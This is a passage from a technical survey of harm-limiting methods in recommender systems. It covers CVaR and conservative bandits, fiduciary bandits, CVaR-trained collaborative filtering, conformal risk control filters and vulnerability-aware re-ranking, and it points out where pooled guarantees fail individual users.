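For a platform, the report comes too late, because the algorithm issues it only after serving the last user and until then keeps choosing the least bad arm. But the algorithm computes the list in every round, so a designer could return to the default policy the first time the list is empty. A designer who wants a stricter test can set the limit on entropic value at risk (EVaR) instead. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (Ahmadipour and Garivier, 2025) studies this measure. EVaR is never more favourable than CVaR at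 the same tail level, so an arm that meets the limit on EVaR also meets it on CVaR.

*Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020) gives a Thompson-sampling version of RC-LCB, but its formula for the CVaR of a normally distributed loss is wrong. The formula multiplies the mean by (1 − τ)/τ, which is 19 at τ = 5%. The multiplier should be 1, because adding 1 to every loss adds exactly 1 to the CVaR. As a result, the algorithm ranks arms almost entirely by their means when τ is small, and the paper's bounds and comparisons don't apply to the true CVaR.

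### Why a well-tuned algorithm sometimes stays wrong

All of these bounds concern expected regret. Fan and Glynn proved the 1/x law, mentioned in the first section, for very bad runs, which typically start with unlucky early results from the best arm. The law follows from how few times an algorithm tries an arm that looks bad.

A site shows each of 10,000 visitors one of two headlines, whose true click rates are 0.30 and 0.20. KL-UCB, a version of UCB with the lowest possible expected regret, mostly stops showing a headline once the evidence against it is strong enough. It shows a headline that never gets a click only about ln(10,000) / −ln(0.80) ≈ 41 times in the whole run. The chance that the better headline gets no clicks in 41 tries is 0.70⁴¹, or about 4 in 10 million. If that happens, nearly all the other visitors see the weaker headline.

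In general, suppose the best arm has a true mean of μ₁ and the second best has μ₂, and the best arm's early results happen to average z, which is below μ₂. Let d(z, μ) be the evidence that each such result provides against a true mean of μ. The algorithm tries the arm about ln T / d(z, μ₂) times, and the chance that all those tries are so misleading is about

exp(−d(z, μ₁) · ln T / d(z, μ₂)) = T^(−d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂))

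The number of tries grows only with the logarithm of T, so the chance that they mislead the algorithm shrinks only as a power of T. A bad run is most likely to arise through the value of z that makes the exponent smallest. For the two headlines, this is z = 0, and the chance of more than x wrong picks falls roughly as 1/x^1.6. For normally distributed rewards, the ratio is ((μ₁ − z)/(μ₂ − z))², which approaches 1 as z decreases, giving the 1/x law however far apart the two arms' means are.

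The opposite mistake, overrating the weaker arm, is much less likely to last. The algorithm would keep using that arm and collecting results, so the mistake would last only if thousands of those results were misleading.

Replacing ln t with (1 + b)·ln t in the algorithm's allowance makes it explore more, which thins the tail. Fan and Glynn prove that any algorithm with a tail this thin on every problem has an expected regret at least 1 + b times the lowest possible. In the headline example, the lowest possible expected regret is about 36 lost clicks, from showing the weaker headline to about 358 visitors. Doubling exploration (b = 1) raises this to about 72 lost clicks and cuts the chance of a run without recovery from 4 in 10 million to about 2 in 10 trillion.

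That is more protection than choosing a headline requires. The stronger reason to explore more is that the designer's assumptions may be wrong. If the algorithm assumes normally distributed rewards with variance σ² and the true variance is σ₀², the chance of a regret above x falls as 1/x^(σ²/σ₀²). When the true variance is twice the assumed one, the chance of a regret above 10,000 is roughly 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, and expected regret grows at least about as fast as √T. Doubling exploration restores the 1/x rate in this case. Fan and Glynn also show that the tail gets heavier when successive rewards from an arm are correlated.

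The theorems for KL-UCB covered only reward distributions described by a single parameter. In 2026, Panda and Agrawal extended the analysis to much broader classes, including all bounded rewards. They proved that, for a suitably generalised algorithm, the chance of picking the second-best arm more than x times falls at least about as fast as 1/x, and the chance of picking the third-best arm that often falls at least about as fast as 1/x². They gave the exact exponent for rewards that come from a known, finite set of values, such as one to five stars. For bounded rewards in general, their bound does not yet match the known lower bound.

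The same mechanism seems to apply to CVaR bandits, though none of these theorems covers them. An optimal CVaR bandit also tries an arm that looks bad only about ln T / K_inf times. A few severely harmed users early on could make the safest arm look dangerous, and the algorithm would then rarely test it again.

### When each user has a separate learner

When one algorithm serves everyone, there is only one run, and although a bad run would hurt the platform, it may never happen. But if each user has a separate algorithm that learns only from that user, a platform with a million users has a million runs at once, and every bad run harms a particular user.

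Suppose each algorithm makes 10,000 recommendations and the 1/x law holds. Ignoring constants, the chance that a user gets the wrong arm more than 5,000 times is 1 in 5,000, or about 200 users in a million. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the figure rises to about 14,000. Such an error is quite plausible, because designers rarely know how much one person's reactions vary, and a person's successive sessions are likely to be correlated. With the right variance and twice the exploration, the expected number of such users is well below one.

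The first 200 would hardly show up in the average regret across users. A platform with separate learners should therefore look at the distribution of regret across users, for example by calculating its CVaR, which differs from the CVaR of an arm's rewards. *Instantiating Bayesian CVaR lower bounds in Interactive Decision Making Problems* (Bongole, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2026) proves a lower bound on the CVaR of regret. In its example, one of two arms is slightly better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. This can represent a population in which each arm is better for half the users.

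For tail levels up to two thirds, and for the hardest gap between the arms, the worst share τ of cases has an average regret of at least

√(1 − τ) / (3√3) · √T

With τ = 5% and T = 10,000, this floor is about 19 units, and no algorithm can do better. The arms in that case differ by only 0.0056 per round, so the most anyone could lose is about 56 units. The floor hardly changes as τ shrinks, and we can learn little from it about the very worst-off users.

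### An arm's CVaR pools everyone's outcomes

The most serious misuse of these algorithms is to read an arm's CVaR as a guarantee to individuals. In the definition Baudry and colleagues use, each arm has a single reward distribution. If each round is a session, that distribution pools all users' sessions without recording which user each session came from.

Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 sessions with the same arm. In 1% of all sessions the outcome is −5, and in the rest it is +1. At τ = 5%, the arm's CVaR is (0.01 × (−5) + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = −0.2, which meets a limit of −0.5. Two very different situations fit these numbers:

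| | Bad sessions spread evenly | Bad sessions concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Who has them | Everyone, once each | Ten people, every time |
| Worst personal total | +94 | −500 |
| CVaR of the arm, by session | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| CVaR of personal totals | 94 | −20 |

RC-LCB would approve the arm in both cases, and more data wouldn't help, because the session-level distribution is the same. The concentrated case is also more likely in a personalised feed, which keeps showing similar material to the same person. In that case the confidence margins are also wrong, because they are calculated as if the 100,000 sessions were independent, when they come from only 1,000 people, ten of whom the arm harms.

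A contextual bandit that calculates a separate CVaR for each type of user has the same problem within each type.

The designer can avoid the error by treating each user's total over the period in which harm builds up as one round, but this makes learning much slower. The example then has 1,000 results instead of 100,000, and the CVaR-UCB margin at 95% confidence grows from 0.4% to 4.3%, almost as wide as the 5% tail. Each result also arrives only at the end of the period, after any harm to that user has happened.

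## Protecting users while the system is still learning

The algorithms in the last section keep using an arm until there is evidence against it. If a platform has a default policy it knows is tolerable, it can instead use a conservative bandit, which gives most early users the default and tries something new only when even the worst result would keep total reward acceptably close to what the default would have produced.

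Wu and colleagues introduced the idea in *Conservative Bandits*, with the example of a fictional company that wants to improve its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. If μ₀ is the default's mean reward and α is the permitted shortfall, the rule is

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t, for every round t

Meeting the target for every round matters because some earlier algorithms met it only at the end of the run, so they could lose heavily at the start and make up the loss later.

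### The budget

The algorithm's budget is the left side minus the right side. If the default's mean reward is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the rule requires an average reward of 0.45 per round, so each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An unknown arm might give no reward, so trying it could use up 0.45 of the budget, which takes nine default rounds to build up. At first, this is much like an ordinary A/B test on 10% of traffic, but the share of traffic used for trials can grow as evidence comes in.

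In each round, the algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following:

1. Calculate an upper and a lower confidence limit for each arm's mean reward.
2. Take the arm with the highest upper limit as the candidate, as UCB would.
3. Calculate the budget that would remain after playing the candidate, counting every trial of an arm, past or proposed, at that arm's current lower limit.
4. If the result is zero or more, play the candidate. Otherwise, play the default.

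Suppose an algorithm is testing four arms at 95% confidence, and one arm's results average 0.60. With the simplest margin in the paper, that arm's lower limit stays at zero for the first 101 trials, so each of those trials uses up the full 0.45. The limit then rises, and the algorithm revalues all the earlier trials as it does. At about 2,500 trials the limit passes 0.45, and from then on the arm adds to the budget. If this were the only arm the algorithm tried, it would need about 1,600 default rounds along the way, even though the arm is better than the default. Clicks would need fewer rounds, because the margin allows for noisier rewards.

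If the default's reward isn't known in advance, the algorithm can estimate it like any other arm's, and the regret bound hardly changes.

### What the budget costs

With K arms besides the default, Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB keeps to the rule in every round with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. Its regret after T rounds is at most on the order of

√(K·T·L) + K·L / (α·μ₀)

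L grows only logarithmically with T. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the extra regret from being cautious. For a default with mean reward μ₀ = 0.5, the factor 1/(α·μ₀) is 20 at α = 10% and 200 at α = 1%.

No algorithm can do much better. For long enough runs, any algorithm that keeps to the rule has, on some problem, an expected regret of at least the larger of

√(K·T) / 7.2 and K / (51.5·α·μ₀)

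This lower bound applies even if the rule covers only the final total, so in the worst case a designer gains little by relaxing the rule in earlier rounds.

Conservative UCB alternates between building up its budget and exploring, which only adds a term to UCB's regret, whereas building up the whole budget first would multiply it. Under that second approach, the system plays only the default until the budget covers the largest regret that UCB could plausibly have, and then runs UCB without checks. With a default reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1, this takes 20 default rounds for each unit of possible regret, so if UCB might lose 500 units, the first 10,000 users all get the default. If the best arm is better than the default by 0.1, those rounds add 1,000 units of regret before any learning starts.

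That term is small if the default is nearly as good as the best arm and the other arms are clearly worse. The algorithm then discards the bad arms quickly, and each round spent on the default loses little reward.

In practice, Conservative UCB is more cautious than it has to be. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version that knew its true budget, and its regret was almost as low as ordinary UCB's. So most of the extra regret came from pessimistic estimates of the budget, not from the rule itself. Their improved algorithm counts the rewards it has actually received, minus a small allowance for luck, instead of valuing each past trial at a lower limit. When the candidate is too risky, it also looks for another promising arm that the budget can cover before it returns to the default. Together, the two changes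 cut regret by more than 51% in the least favourable of 70 simulated problems.

Garcelon and colleagues also studied checking the rule only at intervals, as a manager might every few days. With long enough intervals, the extra regret disappears, because the rule permits larger losses between checks. This trade-off is reasonable for revenue but not for harm to users.

### User features and actual rewards

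In a contextual bandit, the default's expected reward differs between users. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that their algorithm for this case returns to the default only a limited number of times, however long it runs. In simulations with 100 arms, their algorithm followed the rule at every value of α they tried, while the standard algorithm broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds.

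If the default's reward is also uncertain, considering each reward separately can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose a model predicts 0.60 for a new item and 0.50 for the default, and both predictions could be off by 0.10 because user activity that day is unknown. Comparing the item's worst case with the default's best case gives 0.50 against 0.60, so the item looks risky, even though activity would shift both rewards together and the item is better by 0.10 either way. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, puts a confidence limit on the difference itself, which greatly reduced the number of rounds that used the default in experiments.

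All these guarantees concern expected reward and hold with high probability. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) requires the reward actually received to always stay above the limit. Its algorithm adds up the rewards so far and tries a new arm only if the total would still be high enough after a reward of zero. With the numbers above, it also starts with nine default rounds. If the first trial then gives a reward of 1, the budget rises to 1.00, which is enough for two more trials even if both give no reward. The extra regret has an upper bound that doesn't depend on T.

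The certainty depends on a default with a known, constant reward, such as interest on a bank deposit. Du and colleagues say that the reward may vary within a known range as long as its minimum is above zero. Clicks don't meet this condition because a user can always ignore the default headline, which makes the reward zero.

They also apply the budget to mean-variance, one of the risk measures from the section on objectives. Their guarantee requires the weight on the mean to exceed 2/(α·μ₀), which is 40 in this example. For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 0.25, so at that weight the objective is almost the same as the ordinary mean.

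### When users compare two options

Many systems learn from comparisons instead of ratings, for example by showing two chatbot replies and recording which one the user prefers. Algorithms that learn this way are called dueling bandits. A comparison shows only how two options differ, so it can't show how good either is in absolute terms. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) proves that using the budget check of Kazerouni and colleagues unchanged can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

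The algorithm scores each item by its probability of beating the best item available, so the best item scores 0.5. The scores of the better item in each displayed pair are added up, and this total must stay above (1 − α) times the default's total. When the budget runs low, the algorithm pairs the default with whichever promising item would be most informative, because showing the default against itself would be safe but would teach the system nothing.

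Deb and colleagues ran two main tests, each with 10,000 rounds and 50 simulated problems. In the first, an item's appeal was a linear function of its features, and in the second it could be a more complicated function. The safety ratio is the total score of the better displayed items divided by the default's total.

| | Linear test | General test |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted shortfall α | 5% | 2% |
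| Lowest ratio allowed | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio, unconstrained algorithm | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Rounds it spent below the limit | about 100 | about 190 |
| Lowest ratio, conservative algorithm | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret, conservative ÷ unconstrained | 1.39 | 2.69 |
| Regret, always the default ÷ unconstrained | about 4.9 | about 6.6 |

The conservative algorithms stayed within the limit throughout. In the general test, the rule allowed a 2% shortfall from the default, but the algorithm never fell below the default at all, so part of its 2.69-fold regret came from being more conservative than the rule required. It matched or beat the unconstrained algorithm when α was 5% or more, or when there were only 10 items.

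The ratios are averages over the 50 problems, so a single run could have broken the limit without the averages showing it. The researchers also tuned the algorithms' settings beyond what the theory covers, so the tests don't confirm the theorem directly.

The check counts only the better item in each pair, which is a more serious weakness for anyone trying to prevent harm. A pair containing the default and a damaging item passes, although the user sees both.

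### How a pooled budget can fail individuals

Suppose a million users each get one recommendation, and the default is worth 0.5 to each of them. With α = 0.1, the rule still holds if 900,000 users get 0.5 and the other 100,000 get nothing, because the platform's total reward falls by only 10%.

The rule protects users less as the system improves. Once the algorithm finds an arm worth 0.6 to most people, each of them adds 0.15 to the budget, so three of them offset one user who gets nothing. The system could then give a quarter of all users nothing without breaking the rule.

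The three policies from the first section show the same problem. If B is the default, each user who gets A adds to the budget on average, because A's mean is 0.79 and B's is 0.70. A conservative bandit would switch to A even at α = 0, severely harming 10,000 people each week.

A percentage is also hard to interpret when outcomes can be negative. A 10% allowed shortfall from B's 0.70 lets the average fall to 0.63. But the theorems assume that no arm has a mean reward below zero, so the analyst has to shift the scale. If −20 becomes the new zero, B's 0.70 becomes 20.70, and the same 10% lets the average fall by 2.07, to −1.37 on the original scale.

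A limit on total loss avoids this and can be much stricter than a fixed percentage. The method in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) keeps the expected loss relative to the default below an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. When the number of rounds rises from 10,000 to a million, the logarithm grows by a factor of 1.5, while the loss that a fixed percentage permits grows by a factor of 100. But the limit applies to the sum of losses over all rounds, so a few people could still bear all of the loss.

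### A limit in every round

One way to protect users during learning is to set a minimum expected reward for every round, so that good results for one user can't offset bad results for the next. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each action's expected reward to be at least 1 − α times the default's in the same round.

A limit that applies in each round doesn't always protect each person. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) studies many agents with different preferences and applies its limit to their average reward in each round. If the default is worth 0.5 to everyone, an action worth 1 to half of them and nothing to the rest would meet the limit, because the average is still 0.5.

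Without a saved budget, the system also needs another way to explore, because an unknown arm might yield no reward and so fail the test. In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) solve this by mixing policies within an episode, which is a series of decisions such as one user's week of recommendations. Their algorithm finds the most promising new policy and estimates its value pessimistically. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm follows the new policy at only some steps and the default at the rest, in a proportion that keeps the pessimistic estimate for the whole episode above the limit. For example, if α is 10% and the new policy might be worthless, about seven of a user's 70 weekly recommendations can be experimental.

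This spreads the risk across every user's week instead of concentrating it on one user in ten. It again adds a term to the regret, but the term grows as 1/κ², where κ is the loss permitted per episode. Halving κ quadruples the term, and exploration stops as κ approaches zero.

The guarantee covers expected reward in a model where every episode starts in the same state and follows the same probabilities. If 1% of users react badly to material that everyone else enjoys, the model averages their reactions with everyone else's, so the limit holds in every episode even while those users are harmed.

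### A budget for each user

A platform can instead limit how much each user can lose. *Online Certification of Preference-Based Fairness for Personalized Recommender Systems*, by Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, does this in an audit that tests whether a user would be better off with the recommendations other people get. The only way to find out is to show the user some of those recommendations. Throughout the audit, the user's average reward must stay above (1 − α) times what their own recommendations would have given them, so other users' gains cannot make up for that user's losses.

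Learning separately for each user is slow. In the earlier example, Conservative UCB needed about 1,600 default rounds to clear one good arm. One user would need about 45 days at 50 recommendations a day to supply those rounds and the trials in between, and many people use a service far less than that. Garcelon and colleagues tested separate learning with real joke ratings, treating each of 100 randomly chosen people as a new user with a permitted shortfall of 1%. Their algorithm had less than half the regret of the one by Kazerouni and colleagues, but each simulated user had 100,000 rounds, far more than a real person would complete.

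The system would learn much faster if it shared evidence between users but kept a separate budget for each. But if the budgets rely on shared estimates, a user who reacts unusually gets no protection, because her budget looks sufficient even when she is doing badly. A budget based on her own results, as in the method of Du and colleagues, would shrink with each bad result until the system returned her to the default. This works only if the reward measures benefit. If the reward is viewing time, the viewer with depression who watches sad videos for 45 seconds at a time builds up a large budget for more of them.

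Personal budgets also fail to protect users when a single trial can do severe harm. Suppose a user's default is B, worth 0.70 a week, and α is 10%. Each default week adds 0.07 to her budget, and one week of policy A, at −20, would use up 20.63. After 295 default weeks, or more than five and a half years, the rule would allow that week, even though years of slightly better recommendations can't make up for a disastrous one. A budget is suited to small losses that add up, but a severe harm needs a separate limit.

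The default also has to remain available. *SHPRR* (2026) studies a case in which the algorithm knows the default's mean reward but can't play it, as when a company has already retired its old system. The algorithm can then rebuild its budget only by finding an arm that beats the default. If the default's mean reward is 0.5 and the budget is 10 units, 20 rewards of zero in a row use up the budget and end the experiment.

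### Fiduciary bandits

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must act in the client's interest. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) applies a weaker form of this duty to recommenders: given everything the system knows, each user's expected reward must be at least as high as under the default. Surplus reward from earlier rounds can't be used to offset a later shortfall. The system may still choose at random between arms, as long as the expected reward averaged over that choice is no lower than the default's.

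In their example, each arm pays the same fixed amount to everyone, but nobody knows the amount until someone tries it. Arm 1, the default, pays a whole number from 0 to 30, with all values equally likely. Arm 2 pays from 0 to 20 and arm 3 from 0 to 10, so the expected payments are 15, 10 and 5. The first user has to get arm 1, and what can happen next depends on the result:

| Arm 1 pays | Probability | What the system may try next |
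|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 19% | Arm 2 or arm 3 |
| 6 to 10 | 16% | Arm 2, or a lottery between arms 2 and 3 that averages at least as much as arm 1 |
| 11 to 30 | 65% | Nothing |

If arm 1 gives a reward of 8, for instance, the system can give the next user arm 2 with a probability of 60% and arm 3 with a probability of 40%, for an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If that user gets arm 2 and its reward is 9, the system can give each later user arm 3 with a probability of 25% and arm 2 otherwise, since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 9 = 8, until someone has tried arm 3. But if the reward from arm 2 is 8 or less, the system can never try arm 3.

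The rule can prevent exploration even when exploring would probably benefit users as a whole. If arm 1 gives a reward of 11, arm 2 has a 43% chance of giving more, and trying it on one user would show which arm is better for all later users. The rule forbids that trial because the user's expected reward would be one point lower than with arm 1.

Bahar and colleagues give an algorithm that plans the order of trials, since a bad order can rule out later ones. With enough users, its average reward approaches the best that the fiduciary rule allows. The loss compared with unrestricted exploration ranges from small to very large. When the other arms' rewards are uniformly distributed over the same range and the default looks only slightly better, unrestricted exploration achieves at most 8/7 of the reward possible under the rule. In the worst case, where the number of arms is close to the number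 of possible reward levels, the ratio is on the order of the highest possible reward. A stricter version of the rule bans lotteries that include any arm with a lower expected reward than the default. It would rule out trying arm 3 in the example where arm 1 yields 8, and it can reduce total reward by a further, similarly large factor.

The model assumes that each arm gives every user the same reward, so it leaves out the main difficulty in a recommender, which is that users react differently. When they do, the guarantee covers only each user's expected reward, given the information the system has. If the platform can't tell which users are vulnerable, the expected reward is higher under policy A than under policy B for every user, so a fiduciary bandit could give A to everyone, including the vulnerable ones.

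A designer could apply the fiduciary rule to harm instead, so that no user may face a higher chance of severe harm than under the default. This excludes A, because B severely harms nobody. It also excludes every policy the platform hasn't tested, since no trial can prove that a risk is zero. The platform can explore only if the harm limit is above zero. Even with a limit of 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 people have to use a new policy before anyone knows whether it is safe.

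## Applying harm limits in a large recommender

The bandits in the last two sections choose among a few arms. A large platform has millions of items and usually builds each user's list in stages. A trained model predicts how much the user will like each item, a filter removes some items, and a final step ranks the rest. A designer can limit harm at any of these stages.

### Training for the worst-served users

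Many recommenders learn by collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the choices of people with similar histories. A common version represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, and predicts a high score when the two lists match well. Training adjusts these numbers to minimize the average loss across users, where user i's loss ℓᵢ is large if the model gives low scores to items the user chose.

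The standard method, iALS, is fast because it splits the work into small independent problems that many processors can solve at the same time. It holds the numbers that represent the items fixed and solves for each user separately by least squares. It then holds the users' numbers fixed and solves for each item in the same way.

Togashi, Oka and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Collaborative Filtering*, replace the average loss with CVaR over users. Written for losses, the CVaR formula from the section on objectives becomes

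min over c of { c + average of max(0, ℓᵢ − c) / τ }

Only users whose loss is above the cutoff c count. Whether a user's loss is above c depends on the scores of all items together, so the algorithm can no longer solve for each item separately. The sharp corner in max(0, ·) also slows down the usual alternatives.

Their algorithm, SAFER2, rounds off the corner, so that users near the cutoff count in part. Each pass has four steps:

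1. Estimate the cutoff c, using a random 10% of users on large datasets.
2. Give each user a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with their loss.
3. Solve the same small least-squares problems as iALS, with these weights.
4. Recalculate every user's loss.

For example, if the cutoff is 0.50 and the rounding width is 0.10, a user with a loss of 0.70 gets a weight of 0.98, one at 0.50 gets 0.50, and one at 0.30 gets 0.02. The weights don't make the least-squares problems harder to solve, which keeps the computation manageable. The width needs tuning because a very small one brings back the corner and makes training unstable, while a very large one weights everyone equally. Togashi and colleagues have not proved that the algorithm converges, though it did in their tests when the width was large enough.

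Step 4 could also require a lot of computation, because each user's loss includes a penalty on their scores for every item. With 41,140 songs and 512 numbers per song, calculating those scores directly takes about 21 million multiplications per user. SAFER2 uses a shortcut from iALS that summarises all the songs in one 512 × 512 table, which cuts this to about 260,000.

The researchers hid a fifth of each test user's choices and measured recall, the share of those hidden choices that appeared in the model's top 50.

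| Dataset | All users, iALS | All users, SAFER2 | Worst-served 30%, iALS | Worst-served 30%, SAFER2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 0.4697 | 0.4804 | 0.2391 | 0.2428 |
| MovieLens 20M (films) | 0.5263 | 0.5308 | 0.2085 | 0.2152 |
| Million Song Dataset | 0.3590 | 0.3585 | 0.0963 | 0.0983 |

SAFER2 raised recall for the worst-served users by 1.5% to 3.2% and hardly lowered the average. On the song data, which had 571,355 users, a pass took 57.0 seconds, compared with 53.5 for iALS, and both methods needed about ten passes. Minimising CVaR without the rounding had still not converged after 50 passes on the larger datasets, and it served even the worst-off users less well than iALS did. The computation SAFER2 needs grows in proportion to the number of users and items, so millions of each should be feasible with enough processors.

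The gains are small but come with almost no trade-off. However, the loss measures how badly the model predicts a user's choices, not harm. For the viewer with depression, a model with a lower loss finds more sad videos. The 30% tail is also far too wide to protect the 0.5% of users who react as she does.

### Filtering a feed to a set limit

A platform can also leave its model alone and filter the results. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, presented such a filter at RecSys 2025, a conference on recommender systems. Their measure of loss is the share of a user's list that the user flags as unwanted, for example with a "Do not recommend" button. Someone who flags one video out of 20 has a loss of 0.05. The filter works like this:

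1. Score each video for the risk that this user will flag it.
2. Remove every video whose risk score is above a threshold.
3. Add videos that the user has already watched and didn't flag.
4. Rank what is left by predicted watch time, and show the top 20.

The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. The platform tries the filter on n calibration users whose reactions it already knows. For losses between 0 and 1, it then picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

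(n / (n + 1)) × average loss + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 users and a harm limit ε of 2%, the average loss must be at most 0.019/0.999, or about 1.9%. The 999 losses can therefore add up to 19, which is 380 flagged videos among 19,980 recommendations. Here is the choice with invented results:

| Remove videos with risk above | Average loss | Left side of the rule | Within 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.40% | 2.50% | No |
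| 0.20 | 1.95% | 2.05% | No |
| 0.15 | 1.88% | 1.98% | Yes |
| 0.10 | 1.20% | 1.30% | Yes |

The platform uses a threshold of 0.15. At 0.20, the calibration users' average loss was below 2%, but the total loss for all 1,000 people would have exceeded 20 if the next user flagged her entire list. At 0.15, the total is at most 20 even in that case. By the same reasoning as in conformal policy learning, her expected loss is then at most the average, 2%, however poor the risk scores are. Under mild conditions, it is also at least 1.8%, so the rule is only slightly stricter than necessary.

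This argument holds only if a stricter threshold never increases anyone's loss. Refilling can break that condition, because a stricter threshold brings back more old videos, and the user may flag some of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the limit.

The problem occurs in practice. De Toni and colleagues studied logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with more than 300 million daily users. In about 0.11% of repeat showings, users flagged a video that they had not flagged the first time. At least three quarters of those videos had no watch time on first showing, so the absence of a flag meant very little. The researchers therefore refill only with videos that the user watched for some minimum share of their length. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) has since provided guarantees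 for losses that can rise as well as fall, provided that the calibration algorithm meets a stability condition.

The experiment used 5,657 Kuaishou users, 117,695 videos and more than three million viewings. The filter met its targets for reducing unwanted videos only when it used the watch-time check. Removing videos without refilling left short lists and sharply lowered nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant items near the top. Refilling the lists reduced this loss, but recall fell either way because users missed new videos they would have liked. The filter had to remove or replace the entire list to remove all unwanted videos.

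This was a replay of old logs, so nobody reacted to the filtered lists. It also left out the 71% of users who had flagged nothing during the month. Of the rest, 60% had flagged fewer than one video in 1,000. Flags are a poor measure of severe harm, since someone who can't look away from a distressing video may never flag it. But they contain information that watch time doesn't, because flagged and unflagged videos had similar watch-time patterns.

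### Limiting losses relative to the default

The same mathematics can limit how much worse a new list is than the one a user would otherwise have had. Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions*, show each user the new list with probability p and the default list otherwise. A user's loss is the amount by which the new list is worse, or zero if it is better. For losses between 0 and 1, a simple valid rule is

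p = ε(n + 1) / (1 + sum of losses), up to a maximum of 1

If the limit is 2% and the losses of 999 calibration users add up to 39, then p = 20/40, so half of all users get the new list.

Qiao and colleagues improve on this rule by using the sizes of the individual losses. Suppose two calibration users each have a loss of 0.5, and the limit is 40%. The simple rule gives p = 1.2/2 = 0.60. Their method treats each loss as a 50% chance of a loss of 1, so zero, one or two users have a loss of 1 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The corresponding values are 1.2/1, 1.2/2 and 1.2/3, and their average, weighted by those probabilities, is p = 0.70. The guarantee still holds.

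Across six datasets, this raised their measure of list quality by about 0.010, to 0.183. The average loss also rose, from 0.0111 to 0.0125, but stayed below the limit of 0.02. The method therefore gets its benefit by allowing more harm within the designer's limit, and it helps only if the new lists are better on average.

### Re-ranking for a user in crisis

A filter with one threshold treats a person in crisis like everyone else. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, propose RankAid, which changes the order of a list according to the user's current vulnerability. Each item gets the score

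max(0, r − a·v·h + b·v·t)

Here r is the item's predicted relevance, h its psychological risk, t its power to comfort or calm, and v the user's vulnerability, all from 0 to 1. The designer sets the weights a and b. For a user with v = 0, the order of the items doesn't change.

The researchers tested RankAid on MovieLens 1M. They gave the title, genres and synopsis of each film to Qwen 3.5, an open language model, and told it to rate h and t as a clinical psychologist would. The model labelled 18% of films harmful and 48% therapeutic. With both weights at 0.2 and v at 1, an average harmful film loses 0.12 points and an average therapeutic one gains 0.10. The harmful film therefore ranks higher only if its predicted relevance exceeds the therapeutic film's by more than about 0.22.

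| Vulnerability v | Harmful films in top 10 | Therapeutic films in top 10 | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0.0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

Accuracy fell from 0.220 to 0.150, a 32% loss that Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues call slight. That loss may be justified to protect someone in danger. But the harmful films had already gone at v = 0.56, so the last part of the loss came only from replacing neutral films with comforting ones. A designer who mainly wants to remove harmful films could lower b and probably keep more accuracy.

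The test shows that the formula works mathematically, but not that the lists would help anyone, because the same labels drive the re-ranking and measure its success. The researchers also had no data on users' mental health, so they set v to each value in turn for every user. The 32% loss in accuracy therefore applies to ordinary film fans, and the loss for people in crisis, whose tastes may differ, is unknown.

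The labels are plausible. The thrillers *Copycat* and *Assassins* count as harmful, and *Toy Story* as therapeutic. But the paper reports no comparison with clinicians' ratings. Films are also an easy case for a language model, because it may have been trained on years of reviews of a famous film, while a newly uploaded video has none. *Decision4Rec* (2026) warns that language models have memorised public datasets such as MovieLens, and it removes item titles as one check on this.

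Labelling items one at a time also misses harm from combinations of items. *The Users Aren't Alright* (2022) argues that a pair of recommendations can endanger people with mental illness in ways that neither item would alone, and that standard accuracy measures don't reveal the effect on at-risk users. The European Commission's complaint about TikTok concerns the same kind of harm, caused by many permitted videos in a row. Labelled films can therefore help a developer find faults in a ranking formula and estimate its trade-offs, but only vulnerable users' own outcomes can show whether it benefits them.

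RankAid also needs another system to estimate v. With a detector like the one in the earlier example, most users who got the altered list would not need it, but the only harm to them would be a duller list.

### A 2% average can hide a terrible feed

This guarantee, like that of conformal policy learning, limits only an average over users. If a million people each get 20 videos, a 2% limit permits 400,000 unwanted recommendations. These could be spread across all users, or they could make up every recommendation that 20,000 users receive.

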